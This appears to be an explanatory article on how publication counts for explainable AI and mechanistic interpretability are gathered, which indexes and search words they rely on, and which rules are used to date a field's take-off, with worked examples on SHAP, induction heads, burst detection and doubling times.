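# Publication growth in explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability: counts, search words and take-off dates

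## The two fields and the records used to count them

Explainable artificial intelligence, usually shortened to explainable AI or XAI, is research on giving people understandable reasons for what AI systems output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set in training. Both fields respond to the difficulty that engineers specify how a network trains, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, and people can learn almost nothing by reading the raw weights.

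Researchers publish far more papers in both fields now than they did ten years ago. Most claims about when either field "took off" are based on counts of papers in bibliographic indexes, which are searchable databases of publications. These counts depend on how the field is defined, which papers the index includes, and how soon it adds them.

### Explainable AI

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use XAI to mean all efforts to uncover how AI systems reason and behave, and note that its common terms have no universally accepted definitions. They use "explainability" for why a system gave a certain output and "interpretability" for how the system works inside, but many authors use the two words interchangeably. Interpretability is the older and broader term, and it also covers models simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree.

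Much of XAI is post-hoc, meaning that the explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

In an invented example, a bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 60%, against 20% for the average applicant, using only income and existing debt. The model's estimate is 30% with income alone filled in and 40% with debt alone. Income therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after debt, so its score is the average, 15 points. Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 25. The two scores sum to 40 points, the gap between this applicant and the average one. Real models have too many inputs to try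 every order, so the software estimates the averages.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares SHAP with LIME, another widely used method, which makes small changes to one input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model around that case. The paper notes that both methods can mislead when input features depend on each other, as income and debt usually do, and that two classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can yield quite different feature rankings. Neither method examines the steps by which the model reached its answer, so the bank learns that debt counted for 25 points but not how the model computed that effect.

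### Mechanistic interpretability, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those internal steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and treats mechanistic interpretability as one approach within it.

The central object of mechanistic interpretability is the circuit, a subnetwork of a neural network that carries out an identifiable computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally represent the network as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), with neurons as the nodes *V* and weighted connections as the edges *E*. They define a circuit as a subgraph *C* = (*V_C*, *E_C*), with *V_C* ⊆ *V* and *E_C* ⊆ *E*, that performs one coherent function. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe circuits by a practical test of whether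 the subnetwork closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task.

The standard example comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text. Suppose a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A circuit known as an induction head makes "Sally" the likely next word. It consists of attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to the current one. A head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Sally" is marked with "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to words marked with "Aunt", and so copies "Sally" into the prediction. The circuit completes any repeated sequence, including meaningless ones.

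Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model, most often with activation patching. They run the model on the original text and store its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then run it on a corrupted text, for instance one with a different name in the first mention, so that it no longer predicts "Sally". In a third run they keep the corrupted text but put back the stored activations of one component. If the model predicts "Sally" again, that component plausibly belongs to the circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report doubts about how much a restored answer proves. The induction head is also only a partial explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full explanation from input to output would have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved word into a prediction.

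A further obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network, to represent a model's activations using a few features from a much longer list, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a particular person or the topic of sport, and researchers can then build circuits from features instead of neurons.

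### Where the fields overlap

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI. They call it post-hoc, because it studies a model that has already been trained, and model-specific, because its findings concern the parts of one particular model, whereas LIME works on any model. Their definition of XAI covers every effort to uncover how AI systems behave, so it includes the study of circuits. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, adopts a similarly inclusive definition, under which a paper on explaining or interpreting AI systems belongs to XAI even if it never uses the term.

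Others divide the fields differently. Sawant and Krejčí contrast mechanistic interpretability with "traditional" explainable AI, which they say often stops at correlations between inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as part of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the division partly to social history, since mechanistic researchers formed their own community and the word "mechanistic" has come to mean much more than it did in its original technical sense.

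Probing, for example, is on the border between the two fields. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. The technique is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", but many authors now apply that term to it.

Classifying mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI is conceptually reasonable but gives little help with counting papers, because database searches match words. A paper on induction heads may contain neither "explainable" nor "XAI". The results of a search for mechanistic interpretability are therefore not a subset of the results for explainable AI, and subtracting one total from the other does not give the number of remaining explainable AI papers.

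### What each record holds

Bibliographic indexes have different rules for including papers, especially preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review.

| Record | What it holds | Preprints | How soon papers appear | Web article or forum post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | Journals, full conference papers and books that pass selection | From 2017 on, kept apart | Usually weeks | No |
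| Web of Science Core Collection | Selected journals, proceedings and books | In a separate index | Usually weeks | No |
| Semantic Scholar | Papers from more than 50 sources | Yes, merged with published versions | Most sources update daily | Not systematically |
| arXiv | Papers that authors submit in its subject fields | Yes, its main content | Usually days | Only if rewritten as a paper |
| Conference proceedings | Papers accepted at one event | No | At the event or months after | No |
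| Submission lists | Manuscripts under review, where the venue makes them public | Unreviewed manuscripts | Before the event | Only if submitted as a paper |

Elsevier's database Scopus held over 90 million records from about 27,950 active titles in March 2023, according to the publisher's *Content Coverage Guide* (2023). An advisory board considers only journals that have peer review, regular publication and a registered serial number. People suggest roughly 3,500 titles each year, and about 857 get in. Conference papers, which are important in computer science, make up over 12% of the database. Scopus takes them only from proceedings that print full papers, not just abstracts. Company web articles and forum posts cannot enter Scopus through this process. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give this as one reason their searches missed work on mechanistic interpretability, much of which first appeared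 on blogs and forums.

Scopus's rules for preprints can distort a growth curve. According to Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?* (2024), Scopus covers preprints only from 2017 onward, and only for authors who already have a peer-reviewed publication in Scopus. A preprint is therefore missing if none of its authors has one. Scopus also doesn't link preprints to their published versions, so a search that includes both can count one study twice. Any curve that combines preprints with reviewed papers also has a step in 2017 caused by the start of preprint coverage, not by a change in research output.

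The Web of Science is a Clarivate platform with several collections. Researchers who name it usually mean its Core Collection, which Clarivate says covers more than 22,000 peer-reviewed journals and holds over 101 million journal, conference and book records. Preprints are in a separate collection, the Preprint Citation Index. NISO's *Clarivate's Preprint Citation Index Goes Live* (2023) reported that it opened in February 2023 with nearly two million items from arXiv and four other servers. Unlike Scopus, this index links preprints to their published versions, which Clarivate's *Preprint Citation Index* page lists as a main feature. A third collection has existed since late 2025. KTU Library's *Research Commons* (2026) describes it as more than 32 million publications from the past decade that the Core Collection does not index. "A search of the Web of Science" is therefore an incomplete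 description of a method, because a search of all collections in 2026 may return more papers for 2022 than an earlier search of the Core Collection did.

By contrast, no board selects what is included in Semantic Scholar, a free service of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) describe a pipeline that draws on more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers and the institute's own web crawler, and that held 205 million paper records in January 2023. To keep one study from appearing several times, software groups records with similar titles, then scores how well each pair matches on authors, abstract and venue. Semantic Scholar also often links an arXiv identifier directly to the published paper, according to *PreprintResolver* (2023), which describes a tool for finding the published versions of preprints.

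This breadth comes with untidy data. About 60 million of the 205 million records had no field of study, so a search limited to computer science would miss any relevant paper among them. Jacovi, who built his collection of XAI papers from this source, warns of missing fields and inconsistent venue names. The pipeline takes in metadata for academic papers and PDF files, so the index may contain an occasional post that exists only as a web page, but it can't be relied on to include them.

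arXiv is an online server where authors post papers themselves. It goes back to 1991 and covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several neighbouring fields. Moderators screen submissions, but nobody reviews them in the way a journal does. Its great advantage for a count is speed, and Sawant and Krejčí searched it, together with the search engine Google Scholar, because new work on mechanistic interpretability often bypasses the delay of journals. The speed also moves papers between years. If a group posts a paper in November 2023 and presents it at a conference the following summer, the same work belongs to 2023 on arXiv and to 2024 in an index of proceedings.

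The proceedings of a conference or workshop list the papers it accepted. Some venues, including the machine-learning conference ICLR, also publish the full list of submissions, which includes rejected papers and appears months before the event. These lists give an early and well-defined view of a single community, but their categories have start dates. Saphra and Wiegreffe record that BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, first met in 2018, and that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. Earlier papers on the subject sat in other tracks, so a count by track starts from zero however many there were. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so their papers may never reach Scopus or the Web of Science.

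### Why the latest year is usually incomplete

The simplest reason is the date of the search. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka plotted publications from 2015 to 2025 using Scopus data retrieved on April 17, 2025, so their last point covers at most 107 days, or 29%, of that year.

Indexing delay then leaves out more papers. According to Elsevier's guide, the average wait is two to three weeks after publication. Adeosun's *Scopus Indexing Delays of Articles Published in Major Pharmacy Practice Journals* reports a longer median delay of 36 days for 843 documents published in 2022, compared with 3 days in the biomedical database PubMed. In a subset of 212 documents, 91% were in Scopus ten weeks after they appeared online. If the same median held for XAI, a search on April 17 would miss most papers published after March 12, and the 2025 count would cover roughly a fifth of the year. Multiplying that count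 by five would not give a reliable annual total, because conferences concentrate publications in a few months.

Springer Nature tells authors to allow up to six weeks for an article to be indexed in the Web of Science (*Articles not indexed by Web of Science*), but some records take far longer. A contributor to the Academia Stack Exchange thread *Is there documentation on how long it takes before publications are indexed* searched for everything one institute had published in 2014 and found 290 papers in November 2015, 293 in January 2016 and 305 in February 2016. This was one informal check from a decade ago, but most of the late additions were from mainstream titles.

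Adeosun concludes that waiting ten weeks after a period ends is long enough before counting. That may hold for pharmacy journals, but computer science relies on conferences, whose proceedings can come out well after the event. For this reason, Jacovi, who gathered his data in December 2022, advised readers to consider treating that year as partial.

Counts for older years can also change. When Scopus accepts a journal, it now adds issues from the four years before the year of selection, so a journal selected in 2023 brought in papers back to 2019. In the Web of Science, some articles have both an online date and a print date, and a search by year can match either. The same search run a year apart may therefore return different totals for the same past year. The largest error on a chart is usually at the final point, where an incomplete year looks like a slowdown. A careful author drops that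 point or marks it as partial, and gives the date of the search.

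## What counts as the take-off of a research topic

A growth curve plots the number of publications on a topic by year. When people say a topic "took off", they usually mean that its curve was nearly flat and then bent upward, and the take-off date is the year of the bend. Researchers have no agreed rule for finding that year. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) reviewed 55 studies that try to detect or analyse emerging science and technology, and found that definitions varied even among studies using the same kind of method.

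### Share, doubling time and the growth of AI research as a whole

Most of the rules build on two quantities. A topic's share is its number of papers, *n*, divided by all papers in the same source and year, *N*:

share = *n* / *N*

Its doubling time is the time in which annual output doubles at a given rate of growth. If a topic has *n*₁ papers in one year and *n*₂ papers Δ*t* years later, then

doubling time = Δ*t* · ln 2 / ln(*n*₂ / *n*₁)

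where ln is the natural logarithm. A topic that goes from 20 papers to 80 in three years has doubled twice, and the formula gives 1.5 years. It works equally well with shares in place of counts.

A topic's paper count can rise just because researchers are publishing more overall, so its share of all papers matters. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers accepted for the main programmes of five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning. The yearly total rose from 2,445 to 19,800, which is 29.9% a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. A topic that kept the same share throughout would therefore show an eightfold rise in its raw count. The total also grew unevenly, by 11% in 2022, 39% in 2023, 19% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, so a topic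 with a constant share would appear to speed up in 2023.

A different set of conferences gives a similar baseline. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a rise of about 26% a year. This slightly overstates the growth because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. Science as a whole grows far more slowly. In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) classified 985,021 Scopus documents by topic for 1996 and 2,868,636 for 2018, a rise of about 5% a year, or a doubling every 14 years.

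Whether a topic has taken off therefore depends on the denominator. A topic with a constant share of AI conference papers has a fast-rising share of all scientific papers. Analysts can also define AI more broadly. For example, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. Rotolo and colleagues recommend judging growth against other technologies in the same domain, which for a topic within AI means the AI literature.

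### Competing rules for the date

The earliest possible take-off date is the date of the first paper to use the topic's name. Anyone can check this date, but a name can appear in only a few papers a year for a decade before many researchers adopt it. A fixed threshold, such as the first year with 50 papers, avoids that problem, but a large database reaches 50 papers sooner than a small one, so the same topic can have threshold dates years apart in Scopus and at a single conference.

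Analysts can also look for the fastest year-on-year rise, but they have to choose between the largest ratio and the largest number of extra papers. The two can fall in different years, as they did for diffusion models, a type of generator that learns to turn random noise into images or other data. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 128 papers on them in 2022, 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. The ratio was highest in 2023, at 5.9, while the largest increase, 939 papers, came in 2024. Ratios tend to be highest in a topic's early years, when going from one paper to five is fivefold growth. Diffusion models' share of papers at the five conferences fell from 11.8% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2025, although the count still rose.

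A rule based on share identifies topics that grow faster than the surrounding literature. Klavans and colleagues divided tens of millions of Scopus documents into about 100,000 small research communities, using the citations between papers. They call a community's growth exceptional if its share of all publications rises by more than 8% a year, compounded from its previous peak to a target year three years after the forecast. Measuring from the peak avoids counting a recovery from a dip as new growth. In their example, one community grew 14.8% a year over three years but only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak, so it didn't qualify.

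Statistical methods look for the year in which the underlying rate changed. A simple change-point method fits one rate before a candidate year and another after it, and picks the year that fits best. The best-known related method in the study of publications is burst detection, from Kleinberg's *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002). In the version for yearly conferences, year *t* has *d_t* papers, of which *r_t* are on the topic, and *R* and *D* are the totals over all years. The method assumes that the topic is in either an ordinary state or a burst state each year. In the ordinary state each paper has probability *p*₀ = *R*/*D* of being on the topic, and in the burst state the probability is *s* times higher, where the user chooses *s*. For each year, each state gets a penalty that is larger the less probable the observed count would be in that state. Entering a burst adds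 a penalty of γ ln *n*, where *n* is the number of yearly batches and γ is usually 1, while leaving one adds none. The program then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for entering a burst keeps one slightly unusual year from counting as a burst, and lets a real burst continue through a weak year.

*Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) reports that CiteSpace and Sci2, two common programs for mapping research, include Kleinberg's burst-detection method. Tatti, in *Discovering bursts revisited*, criticizes the original method for using the average over the whole period as the ordinary rate and for leaving the user to set the size of the jump. A burst can also come from wording alone. When Kleinberg ran the method on the titles of database papers from 1975 to 2001, "data" and "base" showed bursts in the late 1970s, largely because many authors then wrote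 "database" as two words.

Other researchers want more than growth before they call a topic emerging. Rotolo and colleagues list five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty about where the technology will lead. Wang (2017), in *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics*, turns a similar list into four numerical tests:

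- growth: output, averaged over three years to remove random jumps, rises by a minimum ratio over a set interval;
- novelty: the average at the start of the interval is no more than 100 papers;
- impact: papers from the interval collect a minimum number of citations within it;
- coherence: papers in the topic cite one another at least once each on average.

Whether a topic counts as emerging depends heavily on the minimum growth ratio. Research on graphene, the single-layer form of carbon, went from a three-year average of 39 papers in 2005 to 203 in 2007, a ratio of 5.2. Wang points out that graphene counts as emerging if the minimum is 5 but not if it is 10.

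### Why exponential and S-shaped growth look alike at first

Under exponential growth, output multiplies by the same factor every year. No topic can keep that up, because the supply of researchers runs out, and Rotolo and colleagues describe emergence as an S-shaped course with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. The usual S-curve is the logistic curve

*n*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) / (1 + *E*(*t*)/*K*)

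where *E*(*t*) is an exponential curve and *K* is the ceiling on annual output. While *E* is small compared with *K*, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. Take an invented topic that starts at 10 papers and doubles every year, first with no ceiling and then with a ceiling of 1,000 papers a year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
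| No ceiling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 38 | 74 | 138 | 242 | 390 | 561 |

In year 4 the curves are 6 papers apart. Chance typically moves a count of 80 by about 9 (its square root) in either direction, so the gap is too small to show which curve the topic is on. The gap is unmistakable by year 6, but the topic has then already reached a quarter of its ceiling.

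An exponential curve also has no true bend, so some of the take-off dates that people read from charts result only from the scale of the axis. If the axis stops at 100 papers, the invented topic seems to take off around year 3. If it runs to 1,300, the same topic seems to take off around year 6.

### Abrupt and smooth growth at five AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban argue that growth in major AI topics does speed up abruptly. In what they call a topical phase transition, a topic stays marginal for several years and then surges across several conferences within one to three years. They used software to pick out the phrases closest in meaning to each document, based on its title and authors' keywords, and merged variant phrases using a controlled list. Their main example is large language models. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, then 944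 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their second example is diffusion models. They contrast these topics with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Papers on it increased every year, from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

As a share of papers, language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025, whereas reinforcement learning went from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025. This supports the contrast between the topics, but it also shows that the "smooth growth" of reinforcement learning came almost entirely from the growth of the conferences. The evidence that the other topics jumped is less complete, because the paper judges this from the shape of the curves and reports no formal test for a break. The language-model count roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which fast, steady exponential growth would also produce.

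Their forecasts use a yes-or-no definition, in which a topic "explodes" if its highest annual count in 2023–2025 is at least three times its 2022 count. This threshold depends on the growth of the field, although they say that a relative threshold avoids this. The five conferences together grew 2.27-fold from 2022 to 2025, so a topic could grow that much without raising its share. A topic whose count exactly tripled by 2025 raised its share by only 32%, or just under 10% a year.

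### The early-warning test, and why it missed interpretability

In the second half of the study, Khanbayov and Kurban test whether publication counts can predict an explosion. They flag a topic if it first reached three papers a year within the past three years, grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year. They set these thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to the 223 topics with at least 10 papers in 2022, and checked which of those topics exploded by 2025.

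| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 exploded (27% precision), out of 30 explosions in total (63% recall). A topic picked at random had a 13.5% chance of exploding, so flagged topics were about twice as likely to explode. Many of the false alarms were topics such as federated learning, which were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off.

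Klavans and colleagues report that a forecasting programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, estimated that analysts would get minimal value from a system with 33% precision and 50% recall. They combine precision and recall in the critical success index, a measure from weather forecasting that divides correct alarms by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. The index is 25% for the IARPA figures and 23% (19 / (19 + 52 + 11)) for the conference test.

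Even this result may be slightly too optimistic. Khanbayov and Kurban drew the four criteria from five known cases, including language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes that emerged at the conferences only in 2024. Knowledge of the test years therefore influenced which criteria they chose, although the thresholds came from earlier data. They also acknowledge that the test covers only one split of one field's record.

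"Interpretability" was one of the 11 misses. Its count grew 4.4-fold against 2022, well past the threshold, and its share nearly doubled if the peak came in 2025. It failed the recency criterion because the word had appeared in the data before 2020, so it could not qualify as a new topic in 2022. The test missed "generative models", which also grew very rapidly, for the same reason. The criterion in effect tests whether a name is new, so old work can pass under a new name but not under its old one, however fast it grows.

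### Mechanistic interpretability under each rule

Mechanistic interpretability has a newer name and did pass in 2025, one of 126 candidates that met all four criteria that year. Khanbayov and Kurban also put it on a shorter list of ten topics with especially fast growth. Their counts are small:

| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All papers at the five conferences | Share | Doubling time since the previous year |
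|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% | |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% | 11 months |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% | 6 months |

Over the two years combined, the paper count doubled every 8 months and the topic's share of papers doubled every 11 months. In 2025 the topic still made up only about one paper in 200.

The doubling times are less exact than they look. Although the counts include every paper that the software labelled, rather than a sample, they depend partly on luck, because a few different decisions by conference reviewers would have changed them. The Poisson distribution, the usual statistical model for such scatter, gives a 95% range of 7 to 22 papers for the underlying rate behind the 13 in 2023. The range is 18 to 39 for 2024 and 81 to 122 for 2025.

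The topic therefore grew between 1.1-fold and 4.0-fold from 2023 to 2024, with a doubling time between six months and ten years. The conferences grew 1.19-fold that year, so the topic may only have kept pace with them. From 2024 to 2025 the topic grew between 2.4-fold and 5.7-fold, well above the conferences' 1.38-fold growth, with a doubling time between five and nine months. Klavans and colleagues mention that small counts also swamped the growth indicators in the IARPA programme. Some analysts guard against this by setting a minimum size. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018), which applied burst detection to AI keywords, left out any keyword found in fewer than 20 papers.

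The rules described above give these dates:

| Rule | Date for mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| First appearance in the conference data | 2022 or 2023 |
| First year with 10 papers | 2023 at the latest |
| First year with 50 papers | 2025 |
| Fastest year-on-year rise, by ratio or by number | 2025, the last year counted |
| Share up by more than 8% in a year | 2024 |
| Change point within 2023–2025 | 2025 |
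| Burst, with *s* = 2 | 2025 |
| Three times the 2023 count | 2025 |
| Growth and novelty tests of Wang, two-year interval | An interval starting in 2023 |

The date of first appearance is uncertain by a year because the short list admitted topics that first appeared from 2022 onward, and the published counts begin in 2023. The 2024 date for share rests on growth of 75%, which is far above 8% but could be chance, given the ranges. Wang's growth test needs counts for 2021 and 2022, which are missing. Even if each of those years had matched 2023 with 13 papers, the smoothed ratio would be 3.6, above his minimum of 2 for a two-year interval. The citation and coherence tests need more data than paper counts.

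For the burst calculation, the ordinary share over the three years is 140 / 46,320, or 0.30%, and with *s* = 2 the burst share is 0.60%. The ordinary state fits 2023 and 2024 much better. In 2025 the burst state fits better by 9.5 units, which exceeds the penalty of ln 3, or 1.1, for entering it. If 2017 to 2022 are added with no papers assumed in those years, the burst still starts in 2025. But with *s* = 1.1 it starts in 2024 by a very narrow margin, which illustrates the objection about user settings.

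Counting errors add to the uncertainty from chance. The software assigns papers to topics by label, and one field can be split across several labels. The label "reinforcement learning" covers about 595 papers in 2025, but including related labels raises the total to 1,202. Papers on circuits or sparse autoencoders that never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" could fall outside the 100. The study also leaves out workshop papers, since it covers only the main programmes, and Khanbayov and Kurban warn that this may undercount young topics.

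### The projection of 300 to 500 papers

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but they give no formula for this range. They expect a flatter and longer growth curve than most fast-growing topics have, because they think the spread of large models creates a lasting demand to understand them.

If the conferences keep growing at 29.9% a year and the topic holds its 2025 share of their papers, the topic will have about 170 papers in 2027. Repeating the growth of 2023–2025 would give about 770, and repeating the growth of 2024–2025 twice would give about 1,370. The projected range lies between these figures. To reach it, the topic's output would have to grow by 73% to 124% a year, and its share would have to rise from 0.5% to between 0.9% and 1.5%.

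That is a reasonable middle guess, and it sensibly assumes a slowdown, since 3.7-fold growth rarely lasts. But the range is too narrow for the evidence. Its lower end means tripling in two years, while only 27% of the topics flagged in 2022 tripled in three. Mechanistic interpretability also met the stricter growth condition for the short list, which might improve its chances, but the paper reports no success rate for such topics. Neither 170 nor 770 papers would be surprising. The 2026 conferences will provide an early check. At a steady growth rate, a topic heading for 300 papers in 2027 would have about 173 in 2026, and one heading for 500 would have about 224. A topic that was only keeping its share would have about 130.

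## The rise in explainable-AI papers after 2017

Explainable AI became a large topic several years before mechanistic interpretability did, and many more researchers have counted its papers. They agree that few papers used its vocabulary before 2017 and that authors now publish thousands a year. They disagree about whether the rise began in 2017, 2018 or 2019 and whether it was exponential, mostly because they collected papers in different ways.

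### The first counts

The claim of exponential growth goes back at least to Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites it, along with three other surveys, as evidence of an exponential increase in XAI methods. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* came out on September 16, 2018, so 2017 was the last complete year it could have covered. Its claim therefore describes the first years of the topic, when a few more papers can double the count.

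In the same year, *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, by Alonso and colleagues, found that about a third of XAI papers came from fuzzy logic, a branch of AI that allows a statement such as "the room is warm" to be partly true. Fuzzy logic systems often consist of rules that people can read. The early XAI literature therefore included many researchers who had worked on readable systems long before deep neural networks became common.

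Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for several related terms on December 10, 2019. They saw a need for interpretable models throughout the period, but concluded that interest in techniques for explaining models spread through the research community only from 2017. Their 2019 count is incomplete, which lowers the end of the curve but does not change when it starts to rise.

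### Counts that run to 2023 or later

*Exploring explainable AI* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,781 Scopus documents from 2004 to 2023. The search terms were "explainable AI" and "explainable artificial intelligence", according to *The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Santana, Souza and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same data. Output stayed low until mid-2017 and accelerated from 2018.

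The papers in this set are widely scattered, with the ten largest sources accounting for only 27% of them. The largest, Springer's conference series *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, supplied 497 papers, and *CEUR Workshop Proceedings* supplied 243. An IEEE conference on fuzzy systems is also among the ten, with 57 papers, or about 1%. Fuzzy-logic papers appear elsewhere too, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the third that Alonso and colleagues reported, but it suggests that researchers from other areas wrote most of the later papers.

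*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) extends the Scopus record to 2025. It charts results for several pairs of search words to show how interest in explaining surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow computer simulations, has developed. A search for "machine learning" and "interpretable" returned 8,097 papers for 2025 alone, 69% more than Sharma and colleagues found in twenty years. Much of that gap is probably due to how common the word "interpretable" is, but the rise begins in about 2018 in both searches.

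Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give a later date for the rise. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, for "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" and "explainability" in papers from 2016 to 2024. They retrieved 3,000 documents and kept 1,521 after removing duplicates and incomplete records. They report very few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019, a steep one after 2020, and a peak in 2023 and 2024.

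The shape of this curve is doubtful for two reasons. The download contained exactly 3,000 results, which suggests that it stopped at a limit, especially since Sharma and colleagues found more papers with fewer search terms in a more selective database. The 1,521 documents also average 123 citations each, which is very high for a field where most papers are only a few years old. If OpenAlex returned well-known papers first, the set would omit many recent papers that had not had time to collect citations. Growth after 2020 could then be steeper than the chart shows, and the bend could have come earlier or later than it appears.

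Two counts from the Web of Science show that growth was still rapid seven years after it began. Shrinivasa and colleagues report that Celepkolu and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,961 records and found growth of about 62% from 2023 to 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka used a much narrower search and counted 54% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. The main programmes of the five AI conferences described in the previous section grew by only 19% in 2024.

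### Why the start date varies from 2017 to 2019

Hand-screened reviews provide a separate check on the take-off date. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) started with 1,707 articles and kept 58 empirical user studies, whose number increased from 2018 onward. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 82 papers that met its criteria, all but two from 2019 or later.

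| Study | Papers counted | Start of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Scopus records up to December 2019 | 2017 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4,781 Scopus records, 2004–2023 | 2018 |
| *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* | Scopus records, 2014–2025 | About 2018 |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* | 58 user studies | 2018 |
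| *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* | 82 evaluations with users | 2019 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | 1,521 OpenAlex records, 2016–2024 | 2019, steeper after 2020 |

Part of the difference comes from the scale of the charts, since the growth in 2017 looks larger on a chart that ends in 2019 than on one that includes the 2024 peak. The surrogate-modelling paper's chart avoids this problem with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. It runs to 2025 and still shows a marked rise from about 2018, which makes 2018 the best-supported date for the Scopus literature as a whole.

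The healthcare review is compatible with that date. Evaluations should lag behind methods by a year or more, because researchers can test an explanation on doctors or patients only after someone has developed a method for producing it.

### Jacovi's collection of 5,199 papers

Jacovi did not want to rely on a single search, because many papers on explaining AI never use the label and "XAI" has other meanings. He built his collection from Semantic Scholar in five steps:

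1. He searched titles and abstracts for 20 keywords, including "explainability", "feature importance" and "saliency", and kept papers that matched at least two. This gave 3,101 papers. In a random sample of 100, 99 were about XAI.
2. He matched the titles on lists of XAI papers that other researchers had put together, adding 766 papers for a total of 3,867.
3. He went through the 2,000 works that the collected papers cited most and picked out those on XAI by hand. This added 648, for a total of 4,515.
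4. He followed the citations and references of every paper in the collection, applied the two-keyword rule to the results, and repeated the process until nothing new appeared. This added 709, for a total of 5,224.
5. He removed 25 papers that did not belong, leaving 5,199.

The first search was 99% precise, but it found at most 60% of the final collection. The 709 papers from the fourth step met the same two-keyword rule but did not come up in the first search, so the search tool itself must have missed them.

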